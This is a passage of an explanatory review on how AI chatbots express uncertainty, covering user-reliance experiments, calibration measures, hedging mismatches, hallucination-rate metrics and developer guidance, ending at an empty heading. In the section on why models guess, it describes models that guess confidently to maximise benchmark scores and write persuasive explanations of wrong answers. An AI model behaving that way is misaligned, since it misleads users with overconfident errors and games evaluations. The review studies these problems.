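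A control group saw the advice as GPT-4o wrote it. A second group saw words highlighted in red if the model had given them a probability below about 37%, and in pink if the probability was higher but still below about 61%. A third group saw the same reminder each time to verify the information. A fourth group saw the advice with its reasoning intact but the final answer removed, so they had to work out the conclusion themselves.

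The table shows how often people switched to the AI's answer on the logic questions after disagreeing with it at first. "Wrong advice" includes cases where the person's first answer was wrong too, so someone who swapped one wrong answer for another counts as over-relying.

| | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| Highlighted words | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
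| Reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| Reasoning without the answer | 58% | 37% | 21 points |

The highlights reduced over-reliance by 18 points, but people also seemed to follow correct advice less often, by 14 points. That drop could be due to chance (p = 0.1), but it would be a serious drawback if it is real. People who saw highlights also thought the advice was less accurate and less helpful than the control group did.

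The reminder did at least as well as the highlights, even though it was the same on every answer. Bo and colleagues measured the balance between following right and wrong advice, and only the reminder reliably improved it (p = 0.04). The evidence is weak, because this was one of 12 such comparisons and no intervention improved the balance in the jar task. Participants were also told not to use outside sources, so they could "verify" the advice only by thinking about it again. Accuracy did not differ reliably between the groups in either task.

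When the AI left out its answer in the jar task, people had to do the last step of the calculation to find out what it was recommending, and some evidently decided that it wasn't worth the effort. The share who moved at all towards bad advice fell from 85% to 57%, but the share who moved towards good advice also fell, from 91% to 67%. Withholding the answer may suit a student who is trying to learn, but it would annoy someone who needs a train time.

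Highlighting may have raised agreement in one experiment and lowered it in the other because only Bo and colleagues asked participants for their own answer first. Someone who already has an answer can treat red words as a reason to keep it, while someone without one may find the unmarked words reassuring. This explanation is only a guess, because the experiments also used different questions and shading.

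In the largest test of highlighting, people trusted highlighted AI answers less and also examined them less. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 American adults answers from Google's AI Overviews on subjects such as inflation, vaccines and gun control. Some participants saw orange highlights on text the AI was supposedly unsure about, and others also saw green highlights for high certainty. Trust fell more with orange highlights alone. People who saw highlights clicked less and spent less time on the answers than people who saw plain AI answers, so they seem to have lost interest rather than been prompted to investigate.

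Li and Aral didn't measure whether people accepted right or wrong answers, and several of their questions concerned disputed policies, so the loss of trust they found could be good or bad for calibration. As with the random confidence ratings, people responded to cues that contained no information. They trusted answers less when a small share of users had supposedly found them helpful than when a large share had, although the researchers had picked the percentages at random.

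### Should a chatbot hide what it doubts?

A system that can identify a probably false claim could remove it instead of highlighting it. Do and Geyer (2025), in *Hide or Highlight*, tested this with 148 employees of their own company, IBM. Each participant read four short biographies of obscure people written by ChatGPT and judged whether a statement about each person was correct. They could open a link to the person's Wikipedia page. The biographies contained an average of 34 factual claims each, and about 43% of the claims were false.

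One group read the original text. The others read versions in which the researchers had highlighted false claims in orange, highlighted true claims in blue, replaced false claims with "[..]", or made false claims vague enough to be true. For example, "moving to Paris in 1950" became "moving to another country in the 1950s".

| Version | Correct judgements | Trust (1–5) | Opened the Wikipedia link |
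|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 78% | 3.22 | 58% |
| False claims highlighted | 66% | 3.23 | 37% |
| True claims highlighted | 78% | 3.31 | 60% |
| False claims removed | 86% | 3.87 | 59% |
| False claims made vague | 90% | 3.87 | 56% |

People who read versions with the false claims removed or made vague judged the statements more accurately than people who saw the false claims highlighted. They also trusted the AI more, which is reasonable because their text had fewer errors. But they were not reliably more accurate than people who read the original, and the experiment had only about 30 people per group.

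Highlighting did surprisingly poorly, given that the highlights were based on human fact-checking and were as accurate as the researchers could make them. The group with highlighted errors was less accurate than the group with no highlights, though this could be due to chance. People may have relied on the highlights instead of opening Wikipedia, since only 37% of them used the link, but the difference in link use was not statistically reliable either. Some may also have thought the highlights marked important passages rather than errors.

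A real system would have to find the false claims itself, and it would sometimes be wrong. Suppose an answer contains 100 claims, 20 of them false, and the system flags 15 of the false claims and eight true ones. If it deletes everything it flags, the user sees 77 claims, and the share that are false falls from 20% to about 6%. But the user has lost eight true claims without knowing what they were, and the five remaining errors are in a text that looks more trustworthy than before. If the system highlights the 23 flagged claims instead, the user still sees all 100 claims but has to check the highlighted ones.

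Do and Geyer suggest a compromise in which the system hides doubtful text but lets users reveal it by hovering over the gap. They warn that their findings don't apply to flawed systems or high-stakes decisions. A vague answer such as "another country in the 1950s" may be true, but it doesn't help someone who needs to know which city to search for records.

### Links that work and links that don't

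Unlike a confidence score, a link lets the user check whether the answer is right. It can also make an answer look well researched to someone who never opens the link. In Li and Aral's experiment, adding links to AI answers increased people's trust and their willingness to share the answers with a friend. The increase was the same whether the references were valid, broken, irrelevant or invented. It was larger among people without a college degree and people who had not worked in technology industries. Links led people to click more and spend longer on the answers, but apparently not enough for the quality of the references to affect their trust.

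Many people now get AI answers without asking a chatbot. When Li and Aral ran 11,372 queries through Google in seven countries, 51% of the health queries returned an AI-written answer. A user who sees references under such an answer may reasonably assume that somebody has checked them.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, measured how source links affect reliance. They first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer questions. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong 13 times, and participants ended up agreeing with it in nine of those cases. Repeating a question and asking ChatGPT to explain itself or try again hardly helped, as participants gave the same final answer in 44 of the 47 cases where they did this.

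Looking at a source helped more. One participant asked how many grains of rice would be on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on every square. ChatGPT assumed the wrong board size, and the participant accepted its answer at first, but spotted the error after checking the sources.

The team then ran an experiment with 308 Americans and Theta, the fictitious and often wrong system that Chen and colleagues later used in their study of videos. One question was whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each answer appeared alone, with three source links, with a paragraph of supporting detail (an "explanation"), or with both. The sources were real, relevant and generally accurate. Participants could open them, but the team told them not to search elsewhere.

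The first three columns of figures below come from the experiment. The last is a calculation of what the average score would be if Theta were right 80% of the time and people accepted its right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the experiment.

| What came with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Score | Score if 80% were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 58.1% |
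| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 65.1% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 66.0% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 68.5% |

Kim and colleagues deliberately chose questions that most people get wrong, so the false answers sounded more plausible. Without links or an explanation, people accepted more wrong answers than right ones. Links reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 10 points and seemed to increase acceptance of right ones, as an aid to calibrated reliance should. The increase for right answers could be due to chance, but the difference between the two effects was statistically reliable (p = 0.002).

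Explanations increased acceptance of both right and wrong answers. Chatbots normally explain their answers without being asked, so the last two rows are the closest to everyday use. Adding links to an explained answer lowered acceptance of wrong answers by about six points and left acceptance of right ones almost unchanged. If Theta were right 80% of the time, an explanation with links would produce the best score of the four, but a user who copied every answer would score higher, at 80%.

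Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, while 45 opened at least one on all four questions that had them. In the survey for *When Should I Trust This?*, by contrast, only 39 of 1,000 people said they never verified a chatbot's answers. People may exaggerate how often they check, though they also have less reason to check the answer to a trivia question in an experiment than the answer to a question about their own health.

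When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a source got the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who saw links but didn't open any and 20% for answers without links. Participants chose whether to click, so careful readers may account for some of the difference. Even those who opened a source accepted 63% of the wrong answers. After opening a page, the reader has to find the relevant passage and notice that it contradicts the chatbot.

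In their comments, 45 participants said they had rejected an answer because it conflicted with its sources, which is a good reason. Another 29 said they had rejected answers that came without sources, but missing sources were a poor guide to accuracy in this experiment because the researchers had assigned links at random. Links also made people more confident in their final answers when Theta was wrong (5.4 out of seven, compared with 4.9 for answers with nothing attached), so they could leave some users more certain of a wrong answer.

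The results of the two experiments are compatible. Good links help some people catch errors, and links of any quality make an answer seem more credible. If most of a chatbot's references are broken or irrelevant, users who never open them will find its answers more credible without catching more errors. Several people interviewed for *When Should I Trust This?* had come across links that led to fake or missing websites. They also admitted that they might not open a source when in a hurry. They preferred designs that put an excerpt from the source beside the claim it supports. This would make checking easier, provided the excerpt is genuine.

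### Contradictions as a free warning

Contradictions in an explanation can also reveal an error. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and none of the 12 for right answers did. For example, Theta answered "yes" to the question about Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for South America. People accepted 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83% of those with consistent ones.

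The contradictions were not assigned at random, so the three questions may have differed in other ways. But they arose naturally when ChatGPT argued for false answers, which somewhat supports the idea that self-contradiction is a useful sign of error outside the laboratory. Chen and colleagues later found a larger drop in agreement when they made contradictions equally common in right and wrong answers. Software that pointed out contradictions could help the many readers who miss them, but not with consistent false answers, which made up nine of the 12 here.

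### The interventions side by side

The table below shows the effects on reliance and checking. Percentages are given first for the comparison group, then for the group with the intervention. "Unclear" means the change could easily be due to chance. The rates come from different tasks, so changes within a row are more informative than differences between rows.

None of these experiments directly compared these features with hedges in the text. In the earlier medical experiment, first-person hedges lowered over-reliance by about 15 points overall, more than links did for Theta. But those participants could search the whole internet, which may have made their doubts more useful.

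| Intervention | Sample | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence labels, percentages or source icons | 5,151 (*When Should I Trust This?*) | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
| Uncertainty score for the whole answer | 192 (Villavicencio and colleagues) | 52% → 55% (unclear) | 17% → 23% (unclear) | No reliable change |
| Diagram with a score for each step | Same experiment | 52% → 52% | 17% → 18% (unclear) | Fewer link clicks and searches |
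| Shading for each word | Same experiment | 52% → 57% | 17% → 11% | No reliable change |
| Highlighted words, logic questions | 397 after exclusions (Bo and colleagues) | 56% → 38% | 34% → 48% (unclear) | Outside sources not allowed; more time on the advice |
| Reminder to verify, logic questions | Same experiment | 56% → 44% (borderline) | 34% → 29% (unclear) | Outside sources not allowed |
| Reasoning without the answer, logic questions | Same experiment | 56% → 37% | 34% → 42% (unclear) | Outside sources not allowed; more time on the advice |
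| False claims highlighted | 148 (Do and Geyer) | No reliable change from the original text | No reliable change | Link use 58% → 37% (unclear) |
| False claims removed or made vague | Same experiment | Lower for vague text than for highlighted text | No reliable change | No reliable change |
| Highlighted text in search answers | 4,927 (Li and Aral) | Not measured; trust fell | Not measured | Fewer clicks, less time |
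| Links in search answers | Same experiment | Not measured; trust rose, even with invalid links | Not measured | More clicks, more time |
| Links added to a bare answer | 308 (Kim and colleagues) | 78% → 68% | 33% → 27% (unclear) | People opened a link for 28% of answers |
| Links added to an explained answer | Same experiment | 83% → 77% | 22% → 20% (unclear) | People opened a link for 24% of answers |
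| Explanation added to a bare answer | Same experiment | 78% → 83% | 33% → 22% | Fewer people wanted to ask a follow-up question |

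## How accurate is the uncertainty that chatbots express?

Language models often have a usable internal signal of whether an answer is right, but their wording conveys little of it to users. In experiments with three models, the models' internal confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones much better than people who read the models' explanations could. In later tests, phrases such as "very likely" did not reliably correspond to any particular level of confidence.

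### When a hedge is informative

Like a warning, a hedge is informative only if it appears on a larger share of wrong answers than of right ones. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 yes/no questions and gets 80 right. It hedges 8 of its 20 wrong answers (40%) and 8 of its 80 right ones (10%). Half of the 16 hedged answers are wrong, compared with 12 of the 84 unhedged ones (about 14%).

How much this helps depends on what the user does next. If she rejects every hedged answer and gives the opposite one, she corrects eight errors but changes eight right answers to wrong ones, so her score is still 80. If she looks up the 16 hedged answers and always finds the truth, she corrects eight errors and scores 88. She would catch only about three errors by looking up 16 answers chosen at random. She still misses the other 12 errors, which are all in answers without a hedge.

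Rejecting hedged answers raises the score only if more than half of them are wrong. This chatbot gives four right answers for every wrong one, so it would have to hedge wrong answers at more than four times the rate of right ones. The required ratio rises as chatbots become more accurate. With the same hedging rates and 95% accuracy, this chatbot would hedge two wrong answers and nine or ten right ones, so only about 17% of its hedged answers would be wrong.

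### Calibration error and discrimination

The usual measure of how far a model falls short of perfect calibration is "expected calibration error". Researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, find the difference in each bin between average confidence and the share of answers that were right, and average the differences, giving more weight to fuller bins:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,|\mathrm{confidence}_m - \mathrm{accuracy}_m|$$

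Here $n_m$ is the number of answers in bin $m$ and $N$ is the total. Suppose a chatbot marks 60 answers "90% sure" and 40 answers "60% sure", and 80% of the answers in each bin are right. The error is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.14, so its stated confidence is off by 14 percentage points on average. This chatbot is overconfident in the first bin and underconfident in the second, but the formula doesn't distinguish between the two.

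A chatbot that marks every answer "80% sure" has a calibration error of zero if 80% of its answers are right, but its confidence scores don't help users find the wrong ones. Researchers therefore also measure discrimination, often with a statistic called AUC (area under the curve). AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The hedges in the 100-question example have an AUC of 0.65.

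*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) argues that standard calibration measures miss many failures. For example, GPT-4o may answer "7" more than 60% of the time when asked for a random number between 1 and 10. Each "7" is a valid answer, so a measure based on right and wrong answers misses the skew. The paper also discusses agents, which must repeatedly decide whether to act, gather evidence or ask for help.

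### What models know and what users think they know

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared models' internal confidence in their answers with users' confidence in the same answers. In the first experiment, 122 people in the United States each read 40 questions, along with a model's answer and default explanation for each, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. Some people had multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and others had trivia.

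Participants could not see the model's own confidence. For the multiple-choice questions, the researchers measured it as the probability the model assigned to the letter it chose. For trivia questions, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability it assigned to "true".

| Model and task | AUC of the model's confidence | AUC of users' estimates |
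|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Users were only slightly better than chance at judging the models' answers, and they tended to overestimate the models' accuracy. Among people who judged GPT-3.5's answers, calibration error was about 0.29, and it was almost the same whether or not they rated their own knowledge of the topic highly.

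The choice of questions probably exaggerated this overestimate. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions to cover a wide range of model confidence, so the models got only 50–63% of them right. Someone who expected a chatbot to be right 85% of the time would look badly overconfident on these questions but might be about right on everyday ones. The finding about discrimination is more secure, because adding the same amount to every estimate does not change the AUC.

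In the second experiment, the team varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. Participants lowered their estimates when an answer began "I am not sure". They also had more confidence in long explanations (typically 64 to 115 words) than in short ones (24 to 34 words), and the least confidence in answers with no explanation. The extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for answers that stated only a level of confidence, and there was moderate evidence of no real difference. This fits the later Theta experiment by Kim and colleagues, where explanations made participants more likely to accept both right and wrong answers.

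Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if a model's wording matched its internal confidence. They kept only the judgements in which the two agreed, such as "I am not sure" on an answer with low internal confidence. In this subset, users' estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones. This was a simulation, since no participant used a chatbot whose wording always matched its confidence. People who did might learn to rely on its hedges more, or get used to them and stop noticing.

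Participants' answers did not become more accurate when the estimates improved. On the multiple-choice questions, participants gave the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, whereas the model was right on 39% of those questions. They could reject the model's answer but had no way to check it. To benefit from a well-placed hedge, people need some knowledge of the subject or somewhere to look things up.

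The researchers suggest two possible reasons why a model with a fairly good internal signal would write such convincing explanations of wrong answers. One is that human raters prefer long, detailed explanations, so training on their preferences may produce text that is too persuasive. The other is that once the model has written an answer, the most probable continuation is text that supports it. The researchers tested neither idea, and all three models are now old.

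### Do a model's hedges match its own confidence?

A model might use "perhaps" differently from people but still consistently, in which case users could learn what it means. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, looked for this consistency in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions. They had each model answer a question several more times and counted how many of the new answers contradicted the original. If two out of ten did, they treated the model's confidence in its original statement as 80%. They then averaged the model's confidence across all its sentences containing "perhaps" to get its confidence level for that word.

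Within one set of questions, these levels predicted the model's confidence in new sentences with an average error of 8 to 16 percentage points. On a different set, the average error was 12 to 29 points. For GPT-5, it rose from 11 points to 26. A user who had learned how much confidence GPT-5's "probably" indicated on one kind of question could therefore be badly misled on another.

Most models also kept the difference between hedging and not hedging more consistent across question sets than the differences between one hedge and another. When Liu and Cohan ranked phrases by confidence and included "no hedge" as one of them, Qwen3-32B's rankings were similar across question sets, with an average correlation of 0.88. Without the unhedged sentences, the average fell to 0.27. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it fell from 0.86 to 0.39, though one small model showed no drop. Users can probably learn more from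 noticing that an answer contains a hedge than from weighing the hedge's exact wording.

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest prediction errors of the 13 models (8 points on the same set of questions and 12 on a different one), but the confidence levels for its different phrases were also among the closest together. If a model is about equally confident whichever phrase it uses, the prediction errors will be small, but users will learn almost nothing from its choice of phrase.

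This method measures how consistent a model's answers are, not whether they are true. A model that gives the same wrong year for a bridge every time counts as fully confident, so if its wording matched its measured confidence, it would state the wrong year without a hedge. The researchers had also told the models to hedge when uncertain, so the results may not describe hedges that chatbots produce unprompted. Telling four of the models that they were well aware of their own uncertainty didn't make their hedges more precise. The confidence levels for different phrases moved closer together in all four.

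### What "very likely" means to people and to GPT-4o

Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, compared how people interpret hedges with how often models were right when using them. They drew on earlier psychological research for the probabilities that people attach to 115 hedges, with an average of 336 ratings for each. They then used an algorithm to give each hedge the score that best predicted whether a model's answers containing it were correct. The table shows some results for GPT-4o on science questions.

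| Phrase | People's reading | Score fitted to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Absolutely certain | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Almost certain | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Very likely | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| Likely | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| I think | 0.63 | 0.71 |

Most people think "very likely" expresses much more confidence than "I think", but "I think" was the better sign that an answer from GPT-4o was correct.

The fitted scores shouldn't be read as literal probabilities. If they were, a score of zero for "likely" would mean that GPT-4o was always wrong when it used the word. All the published scores are close to multiples of 1/31, as they would be if the researchers had rescaled rounded scores so that the lowest became 0 and the highest 1. The order of the phrases is therefore more informative than the gaps between their scores. Even the order may be unreliable for rare phrases, because the algorithm learned from only 300 questions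 in each set.

The mismatch mattered most in arithmetic. When Duan and colleagues applied people's readings of the hedges to GPT-4o's answers to school maths problems, the AUC was 0.41, below the 0.5 expected from guessing. A reader who took the hedges at face value would have trusted the wrong answers slightly more than the right ones. Fitted scores raised the AUC to about 0.6. On science questions, fitted scores gave GPT-4o's hedges an AUC of 0.70, and scores learned from one model worked fairly well on others. The hedges do contain information about accuracy, but ordinary readers don't know how to interpret it. The most advanced models tested were GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1, so current chatbots may differ.

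The same paper also shows why a low calibration error can be misleading. A standard statistical correction reduced the average error of GPT-4o's fitted scores from 0.131 to 0.028 on three sets of questions. But the correction adjusts the scores without changing how they rank the answers, so it can do little to help a user find the wrong ones.

One possible remedy is to translate the model's confidence into words that readers will understand correctly. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this. It estimates how confident an answer sounds, corrects the estimate using questions with known answers, finds hedges that convey the corrected level, and has a language model rewrite the answer with them. The method accounts for readers' disagreement about what a phrase means.

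In tests with five open models, it reduced calibration error by up to 58%, with the best result on questions like those used to set up the system. Language models also judged how confident each phrase sounded, and the experiment by Duan and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that models and people interpret hedges the same way.

### Why models guess

Some of the trouble may come from how developers train and score models. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, gives a two-part account that starts with initial training on text. The researchers asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

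A model can learn spelling from patterns, but there is no such pattern for birthdays. It can produce Einstein's because many documents mention it, but someone else's may appear only in an obituary. The number of facts that appear just once in the training text can be used to estimate how many don't appear at all, much as a birdwatcher who keeps seeing species for the first time can infer that there are many more to come. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model that has just been trained on it to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. More generally, they prove that a model's rate of false output is at least roughly twice its error rate at the simpler task of telling valid statements from invalid ones.

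According to the second part of the account, models do not learn to say "I don't know" later because most tests award one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. Suppose a model knows the answers to 70 of 100 questions and has a one-in-five chance of guessing each of the others correctly. It scores 70 if it abstains when unsure and, on average, 76 if it guesses. Guessing ranks it higher on a leaderboard but gives its users an average of 24 wrong answers instead of none. Of ten popular tests the researchers examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit.

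They propose that tests should state a confidence threshold, *t*, in the instructions and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. A model that has probability *p* of being right then expects to score

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

from answering, and zero from abstaining. The first is larger only when *p* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 50% the penalty is one point, and the guesses in the example would lower the score from 70 to 52. At 90% the penalty is nine points. (At 75% it is three, although the paper prints two.) A well-behaved model would answer fewer questions as the threshold rose. Testers could check for this without asking it to state any percentages.

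Other researchers place more weight on different causes. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) treats the scoring account as one of three complementary explanations. Another is a proof by Xu and colleagues that every language model must make errors on some inputs, which would make managing and disclosing errors more realistic than eliminating them. Kalai and colleagues answer that a program with a calculator and a fixed list of questions could say "I don't know" to everything else and never state a falsehood. Both claims can be true, but such a program would be very limited, and nobody has shown how to get the same guarantee from a chatbot that attempts almost anything.

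The third explanation is that models are trained on the preferences of human raters, who prefer confident answers. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) combines this with the scoring explanation and adds that using language models as graders makes the problem worse. If so, changing the leaderboards would not be enough, because a model that loses points for guessing on a public test could still be rewarded for it in training.

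Kalai and colleagues show mathematically that guessing maximises scores on most tests, but they don't show how much of a chatbot's guessing comes from developers' pursuit of those scores. They reprint a chart in which GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards. This is evidence that later training can damage calibration, but it fits the explanation based on human preferences as well as the one based on test scores.

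Giving a model a search engine does not remove the incentive to guess, because guessing is still rewarded whenever the search finds nothing useful. The proposal also offers little on hedging, because it sorts responses into right, wrong and "I don't know". The researchers admit that this leaves out answers that express partial doubt.

### What a "hallucination rate" measures

At least one prominent test does penalise guessing. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, launched AA-Omniscience in November 2025. Its overall score adds a point for a right answer, deducts one for a wrong answer and gives zero for an abstention. The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate". Its page for the current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, defines this as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. The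 rate therefore shows how often a model guesses wrongly when it doesn't produce the right answer, rather than how often it is wrong across all questions.

In November 2026 the firm reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Its figures from late October were 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. These rates are easy to misread because they leave out the questions a model gets right. They don't show that most of what GPT-6.2 Astra says is false, or that it makes five times as many errors as Gemini 4 Carbon.

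Suppose one model answers 90% of questions correctly and has a rate of 59%, while another answers 50% correctly and has a rate of 11%. The accuracies are invented. The table shows what would happen on 100 questions.

| | Model with a 59% rate | Model with an 11% rate |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 90 | 50 |
| Wrong answers | 5.9 | 5.5 |
| Refusals and partial answers | 4.1 | 44.5 |
| Share of full answers that are wrong | 6.2% | 9.9% |

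The two models make almost the same number of errors. A user who accepted every full answer would be wrong more often with the second model, despite its much lower "hallucination rate". The first model is worse in one respect, because it rarely responds with "I don't know" to questions it can't answer.

A model can achieve a very low "hallucination rate" by declining nearly every question it would get wrong, even if it knows very little. In earlier results from 2026, Artificial Analysis gave the lowest rate, 1%, to MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model. Claude Fable 5.2, at its maximum setting, has the highest overall score on the current test (67) and the highest accuracy (79%). Those figures imply that it answers about 12% of questions wrongly, which gives a hallucination rate of about 57%.

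Even specialist writers can get the definition wrong. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, an article published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the rate as wrong answers divided by total answers. But it reports a rate of 88% for a model with 54% accuracy, and at most 46% of that model's answers can be wrong.

Results also depend on the settings and the questions. On the current page, Gemini 4 Carbon has a rate of 4% at medium effort, compared with the 11% reported at high effort. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis also removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' overall scores, so results from before and after the change can't safely be compared.

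Companies use the term "hallucination rate" for different measurements. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) put its hallucination rate at 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's announcement gave much lower rates, 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for Sol. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies and found that OpenAI changed these to 2% and 9.4% later the same day. Both companies found a large improvement, but a buyer who compared OpenAI's 2% for Astra with Artificial Analysis's 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon would be comparing two different quantities.

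## What happens when deployed assistants express uncertainty?

In a large collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity, users were only slightly more likely to question an answer if it contained uncertain wording. The records don't show whether the answers they questioned were wrong. OpenAI and Anthropic have published rules on how their assistants should express uncertainty, but these rules can't guarantee that users will interpret the wording as intended.

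### What developers want their assistants to do

OpenAI's rules are in its Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. In the version dated 27 October, OpenAI (2025) asks its models to express uncertainty "whenever doing so would (or should) influence the user's behavior". The hedge should be more explicit if the model is less sure or if a wrong answer could do more harm. OpenAI also ranks the possible outcomes, from best to worst:

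1. a confident right answer
2. a hedged right answer
3. no answer
4. a hedged wrong answer
5. a confident wrong answer.

One of OpenAI's examples is a request for the MD5 hash of a word, a 32-character code that a computer can calculate but a language model can usually only reproduce from its training data. The hash of "hello" appears on many web pages, so the model should give it without hedging, and adding "If I remember correctly" counts as a minor fault. For "gremlin", the model should express uncertainty and recommend a tool. OpenAI treats a wrong hash as a violation even if the model adds "I believe", and as a more serious violation if the model gives it without a hedge.

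The ranking alone doesn't determine when to hedge, because the wording has to be chosen before it's clear whether the answer is right. The choice also depends on how much better each outcome is than the next. The table uses invented points to show this for an everyday question and for one where an error could have serious consequences, such as a question about a visa rule.

| | Everyday question | Visa question |
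|---|---|---|
| Confident right answer | 10 | 10 |
| Hedged right answer | 8 | 8 |
| No answer | 0 | 0 |
| Hedged wrong answer | −5 | −40 |
| Confident wrong answer | −20 | −100 |
| Best policy: give no answer if the chance of being right is | below 38% | below 83% |
| Best policy: hedge if it is | 38–88% | 83–97% |
| Best policy: answer plainly if it is | above 88% | above 97% |

Both columns follow OpenAI's order, but a model that is 70% sure should hedge on the everyday question and decline to answer the visa question. It can do this only if it can estimate accurately how likely it is to be right. The ranking also treats a hedged error as less harmful than a confident one, which depends on users heeding the hedge. In the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues, people still accepted about half of the wrong answers that were hedged.

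OpenAI tells its models to hedge in ordinary language and to avoid percentages unless asked for them. It suggests "I think" and "I believe" for a best guess with a decent chance of being wrong. Duan and colleagues found that "I think" was a better sign than "very likely" that GPT-4o had answered a science question correctly, so at least one OpenAI model did not use these phrases as the guidance implies. For uncertain numbers, OpenAI recommends ranges or round figures. For example, a model may say that "over 100 species" of large animals died out in the last ice age, but not "127 species", because that implies an exact count.

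OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 18 August 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*. The revision clarified how assistants should handle questions based on false or unsupported premises, and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Handling false premises better could prevent some of the errors that leading questions produce.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its models. Anthropic wants Claude to be "calibrated", which includes acknowledging uncertainty when relevant and never conveying more or less confidence than it has. Deliberately vague answers also break the document's honesty rules if their purpose is to avoid controversy or placate someone.

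Suppose a model is 60% confident that a bridge opened in 1932. By Anthropic's standard, "It probably opened in 1932" is a good answer whatever the true date, because it matches the model's confidence. By OpenAI's ranking, the same answer is the second-best outcome if the date is right and the second-worst if it is wrong. The two standards may still lead to similar answers, since OpenAI adds that its ranking is not a reason to avoid expressing uncertainty. But Anthropic's standard is about the model's calibration, so a model could meet it while users misread "probably". OpenAI's rule does mention the effect on the user. Anthropic deals with reliance separately, by asking Claude to encourage independent thinking over reliance on Claude.

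Both companies use fairly plain words for errors in these passages. OpenAI writes of a "wrong answer", "incorrect information" and "inaccuracies", while Anthropic writes mainly about false impressions and misplaced confidence. Anthropic describes its model in much more human terms, referring to Claude's beliefs and even to "epistemic cowardice". OpenAI's June 2025 release notes do use "hallucinations", but for unintended sounds in ChatGPT's voice mode, such as background music or something resembling an advertisement. These sounds are closer to the word's original meaning than factual errors are.

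### Following the rules

OpenAI has tested how well its models follow the Model Spec as a whole. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) gave six models 596 short prompts and had GPT-5 Thinking grade the responses. The share of responses that complied ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking. The newest model tested, GPT-5.4 Thinking, scored 87%.

These scores are weak evidence about hedging in particular. The test has fewer than three prompts for each of its 225 requirements, and Guo and Wolfe advise readers not to take the absolute scores too seriously. A grader also can't tell from a response containing "I think" whether the model's internal confidence justified the phrase. No users took part, so the test couldn't measure reliance.

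OpenAI has also been trying to remove caveats. In March 2026 it introduced GPT-5.3 Instant, which it said had fewer "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing" and reflected user feedback. Removing a caveat improves a right answer by OpenAI's own ranking but makes a wrong one worse, and the announcement gives no figures for either. User feedback is a poor guide to the difference, because people notice a tiresome caveat straight away but don't know to complain about a confident wrong answer they have accepted.

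### The decline of medical disclaimers

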